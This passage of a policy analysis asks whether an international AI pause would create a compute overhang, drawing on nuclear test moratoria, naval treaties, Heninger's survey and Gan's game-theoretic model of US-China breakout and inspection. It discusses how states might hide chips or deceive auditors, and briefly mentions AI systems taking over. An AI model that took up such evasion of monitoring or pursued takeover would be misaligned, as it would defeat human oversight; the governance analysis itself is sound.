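The closest match was the land speed record, the highest speed reached by a land vehicle over a kilometre or a mile. The record rose steadily between the wars but stalled in 1939, when industry turned to war production. Apart from a new record in 1947, there was little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, aircraft engines kept improving. Jet engines were at first reserved for the armed forces, and private buyers could not easily get them until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years.

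This partly fits the overhang argument, since a war stopped the racing while the jet engine was developed elsewhere. But the record never quite returned to the old trend, and it stalled again after two years. The same graph also shows an earlier pause with no catch-up growth after it. Land speed is a small field, in which the most expensive cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars. Heninger thinks that if the technology had been more important, somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner and progress would have been smoother.

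He rejected several other candidates:

| Technology | What the data show | Why Heninger rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cables | A pause, then rapid growth back to the trend | The next generation needed three design changes at once, so the obstacle was technical |
| Particle accelerators | Three periods of fast growth with slower ones between them | Old designs gave diminishing returns until engineers found new ones |
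| Alcohol in the United States | Lower consumption after Prohibition (1920–33) than before it | No sign of a sudden fall in cost, though he found no usable cost data |
| Nuclear power | Falling costs in the 1960s, then rising costs under stricter safety rules | Nobody expects looser rules to restore the old trend |

The rules on nuclear power have not been lifted, so that example rests on what people expect. Advocates hope that reasonable regulation would make reactors about ten times cheaper to build. If the trend of the 1960s had continued until today, they would be about a million times cheaper. The comparison doesn't prove much, because Heninger fitted the trend to only four years of data and admits that it would probably have ended anyway. But it illustrates a general weakness of the overhang argument, which assumes that the old trend would have continued throughout the pause.

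Heninger suggests explanations for the shortage of examples but calls them speculative. One is that bans tend to last, because the coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. Another is that when a ban does end, some of it usually survives. For example, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, strict guidelines replaced the halt, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

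A ban also damages the excitement that new technologies depend on. Investors move their money elsewhere and may bring it back quickly, but students choose other careers and experienced staff leave, which takes longer to reverse. The American test organisation lost people similarly after 1958. Heninger's remaining explanation is that a ban weakens demand for the input. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so this doesn't apply to land speed records, which may be why the pattern appeared there.

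Of these explanations, the durability of bans seems the weakest for agreements between rivals. Domestic rules have a regulator and supporters to defend them, whereas either party can end an arms limit. The Soviet halt of 1985, the missile treaty and New START all ended without a replacement. Even for domestic policy the evidence is mixed. Heninger cites a study of closely decided American state referendums in which the chance of a policy still being in force fell to about 40 per cent over a few decades and then levelled off. Most of those policies therefore ended, though seldom on a fixed date with everyone ready to start again.

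His one-word summary is "No", but his conclusion is milder. He considers an overhang plausible and worth worrying about, but thinks AI progress would more probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause.

### Replies to the survey

Some readers thought Heninger's examples contradicted him. One asked why the summary was "No" when land speed records were at least a partial yes. Another argued that nuclear power has a large overhang of designs, because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. This reader expected that lifting the rules would bring slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster growth. Costs would not return to the old trend, in this reader's view, because the price of materials sets a floor.

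A broader version of this objection holds that overhangs are normal, because every invention depends on some last missing part, and the other parts accumulate until it is available. The steam engine existed as a toy in antiquity and became useful only once metalworking and physics had advanced enough. Heninger answered that such histories can produce the same curve as a government's pause, but by a different mechanism. He added that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like an overhang.

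Heninger is right about the mechanism, but his critics have found a gap between his evidence and his summary. He reports how many graphs he examined, but not how many contained a pause caused by something outside the technology. Most products in a cost database have never been banned, so their graphs can't count against the overhang argument. One partial overhang would be a fairly high rate if only five graphs had a suitable pause, but a low rate if fifty did. Heninger says many pauses preceded similar or slower growth, which suggests a low rate, but he doesn't say how many of those pauses had an outside cause.

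Another reply is that the survey is sound but does not apply to AI. A reader of AI Impacts wrote that the bottleneck in most technologies is research into the technology itself, so nothing useful accumulates while that research is stopped. For AI the bottleneck might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper with or without a pause. Another reader argued that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had already shown the effect of better hardware, because researchers often set new records soon after it arrived.

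This is a stronger objection, and the land speed record supports it. In that case, the input that limited progress kept improving during the pause, and growth afterwards was fast. On this view, the many technologies in which the input mattered less are weak evidence about AI. However, the objection assumes that compute would keep getting cheaper regardless of a pause, which Heninger doubts. The hardware examples also come from years without a pause, so they show that AI responds quickly to better inputs, but not how much would build up during a pause or how well companies would keep their research teams together.

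### What a small sample can support

Four restarts of nuclear testing have reliable counts before and after: the Soviet and American ones of 1961, the Soviet one of 1987 and the French one of 1995. In all four, testing at first ran at least slightly faster than the old average, but the total probably rose above the old trend only in the Soviet series of 1961–62. The American restart of 1961 was a response to the Soviet one, so there are only three independent cases.

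One of the three cases ended that way, but three cases are too few to estimate how often pauses do. If they were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1 to 91 per cent. A researcher would need 29 independent pauses without such an outcome to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it follows fewer than one pause in ten. Governments have not halted nuclear testing that many times, and adding pauses involving warships, missiles and uranium would mix activities that restart at very different speeds. The cases are also not random, because governments decide when to end a halt.

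A small sample is more useful against sweeping claims, since one good counterexample can refute them. The Soviet restart of 1987 shows that a country can resume testing with working test sites, a backlog and a rival that never stopped, and still not make up the lost tests. The Soviet series of 1961 shows that a halt doesn't always cause a lasting delay. Taken together, the cases suggest a quick return to roughly the old pace as a reasonable first guess. They give much less support to a forecast that activity will rise above its old trend, unless there is a separate reason to expect greater effort.

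Better evidence may be available outside arms control. One reader of Heninger's survey suggested studying inputs whose patents had expired. When a patent expires, the price of the input often falls sharply on a date fixed in advance, and researchers could measure how quickly the products that depend on it then improved. That would test whether cheaper inputs lead to faster progress in many more cases, though it would leave out the rivalry that shaped every restart of nuclear testing.

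## Formal models of an AI pause: growing compute and shrinking warning time

Past restarts are few, and none followed a halt during which the main input doubled every six months, as AI compute has been doing. A formal model can show what such growth would do to an agreement under stated assumptions, though it can't replace the missing evidence. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, models a pause between two rival countries. In the model, the time available to respond to a secret breakout shrinks even while both sides comply, until policing the agreement costs more than it is worth to them.

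### Plan A

The model is based on Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

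In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the two governments would enforce the deal. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. During the pause, AI systems would work on alignment under close guard. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going slowly is that the deal falls apart, so it matters a lot how long it could last.

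### Why the warning time shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader and improves both by doing its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already developed, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows. It has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, which is slow, so it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level rather than six. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements.

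If both countries instead pause and keep their promise, the gap between them stays the same, but both go on installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. The time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it cheats at the start to 8.61 months if it cheats after one year and 5.74 after two. This time falls by less than half each year because extra compute does not speed up diffusion.

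The leader keeps its lead only if it can detect the breakout and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Inspectors who needed ten months to expose cheating would be fast enough for a breakout at the start of the pause, but too slow for one that began a year later. A fixed margin of warning, like the one-year breakout time American negotiators wanted from Iran, is therefore hard to preserve by freezing AI capability alone.

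The model also produces a burst of progress when the pause ends. Without a pause, the leader would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. After a 36-month pause, the same progress would take 3.6 months, five times faster, because the leader would have much more compute. It would still finish 21.6 months later than without the pause, a delay equal to 60% of the pause's length.

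### The agreement as a game

A short warning time is a problem only if a country wants to cheat. Gan assigns values to the outcomes to see when one would want to. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the strategic benefits of AI is worth 4, split equally if both countries pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do.

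| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

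A country that cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if its rival catches it in time, because the two then race, and 3.2 if it goes undetected. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent, cheating yields 2.5 on average, the same as complying. Inspectors therefore need only about a one-in-three chance of finding a breakout in time to remove the incentive to cheat.

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make against a continuing violation. The chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *m* × *w* is 0.383. With a 12-month window, that requires an *m* of 0.0319, or one finding every 31 months on average. The countries need more monitoring if the window is shorter.

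Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring reduces each one's payoff by 27 times *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than it gains from cooperating, so both would do better to race.

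| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation is barely worthwhile at month 18 and not worthwhile at month 24. Gan's example uses a 36-month pause, but Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. On these inputs, the agreement would stop being worthwhile with more than three years left.

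Deterrence is a weak standard because it means only that cheating leaves the cheater worse off on average. With the minimum monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, inspectors would have only about a 49 per cent chance of catching a first-day breakout in time. A government that thought one successful breakout would be a disaster would want much better odds, and on these figures no mutually acceptable level of monitoring would provide them.

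### What changes the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

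Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Cutting the game's 10 per cent risk by the same proportion raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough, although the follower still catches up just as fast. The improvement assumes that inspectors can check the safety research without adding much to the cost of monitoring.

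Cheaper monitoring has a larger effect. Gan's example ends at 31.8 months, with cooperation still intact, because a breakout begun then could not succeed before the 36-month pause finished.

A follower that has the leader's compute but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, mostly because it no longer depends on diffusion. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original price. At half the price they could reach an agreement, but Gan's formula suggests it would last only about five months.

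This case matters because Plan A would itself make the two countries more equal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, reports that the American share of world compute would fall from about 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 per cent. Companies would also have to publish their new algorithms, which would erode any lead in methods.

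If the rivals have equal capability as well as equal compute, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately, so the warning time depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a decisive lead is equivalent to 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4. If six months is enough, the agreement never starts, at least at the original price of monitoring.

### How far to trust the numbers

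Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the last date depends heavily on them. If control were worth three times as much as survival instead of four, the same equations would put the last date near month 30. At six times, it would be near month 12. Governments that care more about winning are harder to deter, but nobody can measure how much they care to within a factor of two. The result that warning time shrinks is therefore much more reliable than the date of 18.9 months.

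The game also assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, compared with 80 per cent in Gan's simulation of the scenario it is meant to test. At 80 per cent, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter it, however good the monitoring. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable. With these risks, cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

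Lower risks don't solve the problem either. If an unpaced leader would face a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but a pause is worth so little that cooperation becomes unsustainable almost immediately. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 5.3. The danger of a race thus gives countries a reason to pause but also makes them less willing to resume racing to punish a cheat.

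A more basic difficulty is that in Gan's own calibration, a follower that breaks out still finishes second. If it starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader after a year. It then has nobody ahead of it to learn from, and its own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6.

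The payoff of 3.2 for a breakout therefore assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for a cyberattack or other coercion. This is plausible, since military advantages don't have to be permanent to be useful. But if what matters is who finishes first, this follower has little reason to cheat, and its shrinking catch-up time doesn't threaten the agreement. The leader might still be tempted to cheat. Gan assumes that the window for answering a breakout by the leader is fixed at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the date moves to month 12.4.

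The benefit of pausing also depends on what the simulations assume about the slower programme after the first country finishes. If the first country can somehow end the danger from the other's programme, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. If the slower programme continues until it also finishes, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 79 per cent.

### The security cost of being inspected

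The only drawback of monitoring in Gan's game is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by contrast, treat the budget cost of inspection as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and focus on what inspectors learn besides whether the other side is cheating. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

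In their model, an agreement therefore requires the inspected country to be open enough for its rival to detect cheating quickly, but not so open that the rival would do better by attacking, or by using the information in an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the countries don't reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because it feared exposing their weaknesses, and Khrushchev later resisted inspection for much the same reason. Limits on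 capital ships were easier to agree on because states could verify them through ordinary espionage.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a shrinking window need not end an agreement. If inspection has no security cost, a deal is always possible, no matter how quickly one side could break out. Perfect monitoring would expose a breakout at once, and although the other side might still respond slowly, it would respond no more slowly than without a deal, so neither side would lose by signing. Gan's agreement expires because monitoring has a substantial cost, which is another assumed number. If Coe and Vaynman are right that inspections are cheap, the date of 18.9 months is much too early.

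A pause may still become harder to sustain over time, however. Coe and Vaynman also show that the faster a country can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it. As compute grows during a pause, each country would have to accept more intrusive inspections to provide the same assurance. It might eventually refuse because of what the inspectors would see, long before the cost of inspections became a problem.

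How severe this would be for AI is unclear. By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, inspections are most dangerous to a country when the restricted activity is easy to hide, closely resembles civilian work or takes place alongside other secrets. Large data centres are hard to hide, and private companies own many of them. But the same chips can train a new model, serve customers or do military work, so an inspector may have to look closely to tell which they are doing.

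Better technology might let countries be more transparent with less loss of security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify limits on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes combines special monitoring hardware with a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run privacy-preserving computations. These computations are meant to let one side check a claim about the other's work without seeing the work itself. Scher and colleagues still count leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their own proposed agreement.

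### Hidden chips and open collapse

The AI Futures Project has modelled breakout by estimating what a country could do with chips it hid before the deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Hidden stocks of this size are realistic. A comment under *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute with a year's preparation. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for detection. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Members of the Plan A team had different intuitions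 about covert projects and say their modelling remains very uncertain.

In Gan's model, the secret programme benefits from all the growth in the follower's compute. Under Plan A, by contrast, new chips would go straight to audited data centres, so a secret programme would have to rely on its original stock or deceive the auditors. If neither allowed it to grow, its research would not speed up each year, and the warning time would shrink much more slowly. The growing stock of declared chips would be most useful to a country that broke out openly and took over its own data centres. Its rival would see this happen, but might not have long to respond.

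Open collapse of the deal also looks more likely than a secret breakout. In a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors put the chance of a secret project reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent, and the chance of the deal dissolving or seriously degrading by then at about 50 per cent. These are judgements about a hypothetical world, but they suggest that better detection would address the smaller problem.

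Davidson estimates how fast AI might progress after such a collapse. In his account, Plan A pauses software improvements from about 2030 while compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a software-driven burst of progress about five times faster. Progress that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A country that broke out could also use published algorithms that regulators had banned.

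The most extreme of these figures are doubtful. Under Gan's assumption about research speed, the full 10,000-fold increase in compute would make research 100 times faster, not 600, so the year of progress would take nearly four days. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also objected that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more compute lets researchers run more experiments but doesn't produce the first result sooner. Researchers would have to avoid almost every such delay to fit a year of progress into a day. Even a much smaller speed-up could still leave other governments little time to react.

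Plan A would deter cheating by letting each country destroy the other's data centres. Most American data centres would be in Mongolia and most Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could reach them. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Gan's milder response, restarting one's own programme, avoids that loss, but if a race is very dangerous, the threat to restart has the credibility problem described above.

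### Limiting compute as well

In Gan's model, catch-up time falls during a pause only because compute grows. If compute stayed constant, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up after five years, so shrinking catch-up time would not end cooperation. Slower compute growth would also help, and Plan A already slows it. According to a supplement that Davidson quotes, compute would grow by only 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. At that rate it would double every one to three years, compared with every six months in Gan's model.

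Gan's formula for equal rivals shows how much this matters. If *g* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity (half that of compute) and a lead of *L* months is decisive, the warning time at month *d* is ln[1 + (e^(*gL*) − 1)e^(−*gd*)] ÷ *g*. With a decisive lead of 12 months, and the original payoffs and monitoring cost, it gives these results:

| Compute doubles every | Growth in compute over five years | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
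|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 1,000-fold | 12 |
| 12 months | 32-fold | 22 |
| 18 months | 10-fold | 31 |
| 36 months | About 3-fold | 60 |
| Never | None | No expiry |

The agreement would last the whole five-year pause at the slowest rate of compute growth in Plan A, but less than two years at the fastest. So Gan's main example probably makes Plan A look more fragile than it is, but the plan's compute limits may still be too loose. They also wouldn't help if a six-month lead were decisive, because the warning time would be too short from the first day.

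Compute growth might also slow without a rule, since a pause could weaken demand for chips. Gan treats the growth rate as fixed and acknowledges this as a limitation. Scher and colleagues would prohibit large training runs, restrict research on algorithms and track chips. These measures would slow AI progress but would not by themselves stop countries from accumulating chips for permitted uses.

Davidson would go further and begin by banning new chip factories and additional compute, while letting software improve slowly. This would leave less room for a sudden jump in capability. He also argues that it keeps more options open, because a government can allow more data centres later much more easily than it can persuade people to destroy existing ones. *Additional Research for Plan A*, by the project's own researchers, agrees that a version that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce.

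Advancing AI through better software rather than more compute has two serious drawbacks. Larger models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller models that reach the same ability through less transparent methods, so Plan A favors progress through compute. Software improvements are also harder than chips to keep from secret projects.

A limit on compute would also make hidden chips more important. If a country hides 1.5 per cent of the world's compute, its share stays the same if the total is fixed, but falls to 0.015 per cent if audited data centres increase the total a hundredfold. Growth in declared compute therefore makes a secret breakout less dangerous but an open one more dangerous. The case for a strict cap is strongest if Plan A is right that the deal is much more likely to collapse than to fail through undetected cheating.

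## Comparing the cases with AI: which features carry over

The historical arms limits show which conditions made a restart fast or slow, and an AI pause would share some of those conditions. These cases can't confirm or refute what formal models predict about an AI pause.

| Feature | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Warships, 1922–36 | North Korea and Iran | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Explosions | Size and total tonnage of ships | Reactor fuel, uranium and centrifuges | Compute, research or capability, depending on the proposal |
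| Inputs that keep improving | Warhead designs | Aircraft, machinery and ship designs | Knowledge of centrifuges | Chips, algorithms and training data |
| Whether others can see preparation | Partly | Yes for ships, no for designs | Yes at declared sites | Yes for data centres, hardly at all for research |
| Who stays outside | France | Germany | Every other country | Countries and companies with less compute, and secret projects |
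| How the limit ends | Two days' notice | Two years' notice | North Korea within weeks, Iran in steps | Undecided |
| Whether speed adds danger | A little | A little | Yes, close to a first weapon | Possibly a great deal |

### Finding something to count

A government can count explosions and weigh ships, but AI progress has no obvious unit of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help, but less than other methods, because developers could game it. For example, it says a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay within the limit. Pachocki acknowledges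 that the measure misses progress made after the first stage of training.

Many proposals limit compute instead. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors can measure compute and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. The nearest precedent is the Iran agreement, which capped centrifuges and uranium, the inputs to a bomb. But unlike a kilogram of uranium, a given amount of compute can produce better results each year. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

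At that rate, a developer who kept to a fixed cap on training compute for five years could end up building a system that would have needed about 180 times the cap at the start. The estimate's margin of error, from 5 to 14 months for each halving of the compute needed, widens the range to between 20 and 4,000 times. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. But a compute cap would probably still let much progress continue, so less delayed progress would build up than under a complete halt.

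A cap could also change what researchers work on. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that developers now neglect hard-to-find efficiency gains because more compute keeps arriving, and that a cap would push them to look for these gains. If some of the resulting methods also worked at larger scale, models could end up more capable after the cap than they would have been without it, though the commenter expects that most would not scale. Naval designers responded similarly to tonnage limits by developing lighter and more efficient machinery, which was useful but did not make rearmament sudden.

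### Whether chips would keep improving

The overhang argument depends on chip production continuing during the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists ways AI progress supports its own inputs: better models bring in revenue, attract investment and help companies keep their researchers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that investors tend to increase spending in steps, checking the returns on released products before they pay for the next expansion. A pause that held back new products would interrupt this cycle.

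British makers of armour plate lost much of their capacity when battleship orders stopped. Chip makers would fare better during an AI pause if AI companies could still serve customers, and data centres already under construction would probably open anyway. Weaker demand is therefore a good objection to the overhang argument if the halt is long and complete, but a poor one if the pause lasts a year or two and lets companies keep selling.

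### Capacity that companies could switch back

Chips can move between permitted and forbidden work much more easily than shipyards can. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of its compute that a company spends on capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips. They might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The plan illustrates the change with one example company:

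| Use of compute | Share without a cap | Share with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1 or 2 per cent serves customers but also produces training data.

The plan keeps the chips running, so a company could switch them back to research. Returning to its old allocation would presumably take days or weeks and would give its researchers 3.4 times as much compute without any new chips. The company would also have to cut its service to customers by more than half, and they would notice. The lost revenue might deter a company acting alone, but probably not a government that believed it was in an emergency.

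Lifting a percentage cap would still cause a smaller jump in research compute than ending a full halt. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, 19 per cent of it would exceed the original research allocation after about 11 months, so researchers would be absorbing new chips throughout. Lifting the cap would increase research compute 3.4-fold, whether after one year or three. On Gan's assumption about research speed, work would then go a little less than twice as fast. After a complete two-year halt, researchers would have 16 times the compute they had last used, and would work about four times as fast.

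The plan's greater weakness is that it gains little time. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research) by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

Stricter versions would leave more capacity unused. Lifland and colleagues warn that if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, they might generate training data for use after the pause, and their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. They worry more about unused research capacity under an international agreement, which could last for many years, than under a domestic rule. The American think tank IFP proposes that once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies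 should have incentives to move compute and staff from the risky work to uses such as running models and building applications. This would keep both chips and skilled people available.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) favours a pause in which a single company stops training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others don't follow. Such a company could probably restart quickly because it would keep its staff in practice, as Los Alamos did with some of its test groups.

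### What inspectors could see

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies lessons from arms inspection to a possible agreement between the United States and China, under which each country would declare any training run above a set amount of compute before starting it. Research on inspection suggests that some weapons are far easier to monitor than others. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large AI data centres fall in between, since they are easy to find but can do many kinds of work.

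To check a declared run, inspectors might need to know how the chips are connected and what they are doing. The same information would show how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks lie. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and that let the inspected country check the data collected. It is not yet known whether such systems would work against a hostile government.

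Algorithms and plans are even harder to monitor, as Japan's work on the Yamato design suggests. Carlsmith compares secret research on algorithms to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran for many years at many sites because the treaty banning such weapons had no effective verification. He thinks surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret AI research would itself be frightening. But this research currently needs a lot of compute for experiments, so tracking most chips would make it slower and smaller.

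The history of secret preparation therefore applies well to AI and supports the overhang argument. A country could reach the end of a pause with methods it had tried on small models and a plan for the first large run. It could not be sure the methods would work at full scale, just as weapons designers could not be sure of a warhead they had never tested. Some of the methods would probably work less well than expected.

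Daley also warns that better instruments won't settle how much verification is enough. The inspection quotas that Washington and Moscow argued over in 1963 reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than seismology. Daley expects the same argument about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon. If politicians demand more certainty, inspectors need more access, which increases the fear of spying. Countries then withhold data, which creates more uncertainty.

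### Outsiders and rivals

A pause has to allow for countries that never joined it. Carlsmith calculates that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader paused and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. A developer with a hundredth of the compute would need about four and a half years. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, so China is close to the first case. But Lifland and colleagues think China is only four to eight months behind and would catch up in about a year if the United States paused alone.

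Rivalry and war also explain most of the American naval expansion, so the naval case is weak evidence that inputs accumulate during a moratorium and cause a rapid breakout when it ends.

For AI, however, a new threat and a stored input would reinforce each other. In 1940, Congress had to pay for new shipyards and wait years for many of the ships. A government that felt threatened at the end of an AI pause would have a motive to scale up quickly, and the overhang would give it the means, since most of the chips it needed might already be installed and in use by customers. North Korea is the closest precedent, because its quarrel with the United States broke out while it still held its stored fuel.

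Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have no comparable reason to accept limits or even to give warning. The history would then help governments design inspections, but it wouldn't show whether they would want an agreement at all.

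This seems largely right. The naval treaties are a partial exception, because Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals for more than a decade. But a modest lead in battleships could not have given any country permanent control over the others, whereas some people expect a lead in AI to do so.

### How the limit ends

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of eight arms-control and environmental agreements. None specifies when the limits would have served their purpose and could end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. The Washington naval treaty required two years' notice but no reason. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, had no end date but let a party withdraw because of "extraordinary events", as the United States did in 2002.

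A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents. But Finke warns that AI developers who expected no renewal could use the remaining time to "prepare for increased development efforts", as Britain did with its new battleships in the 1930s. Finke adds that the agreement might also have to restrict such preparation, which would make it harder to enforce.

Finke proposes a five-year cap on training compute. During that time, a new international organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. If the member countries could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. The cap would ideally rise in steps, which would probably do more to prevent a burst than any particular length of term. However, a country that wanted the cap gone could reject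 every set of conditions and then refuse the extension, so all the limits might still end on a single date.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 70% of notice periods were longer than four months.

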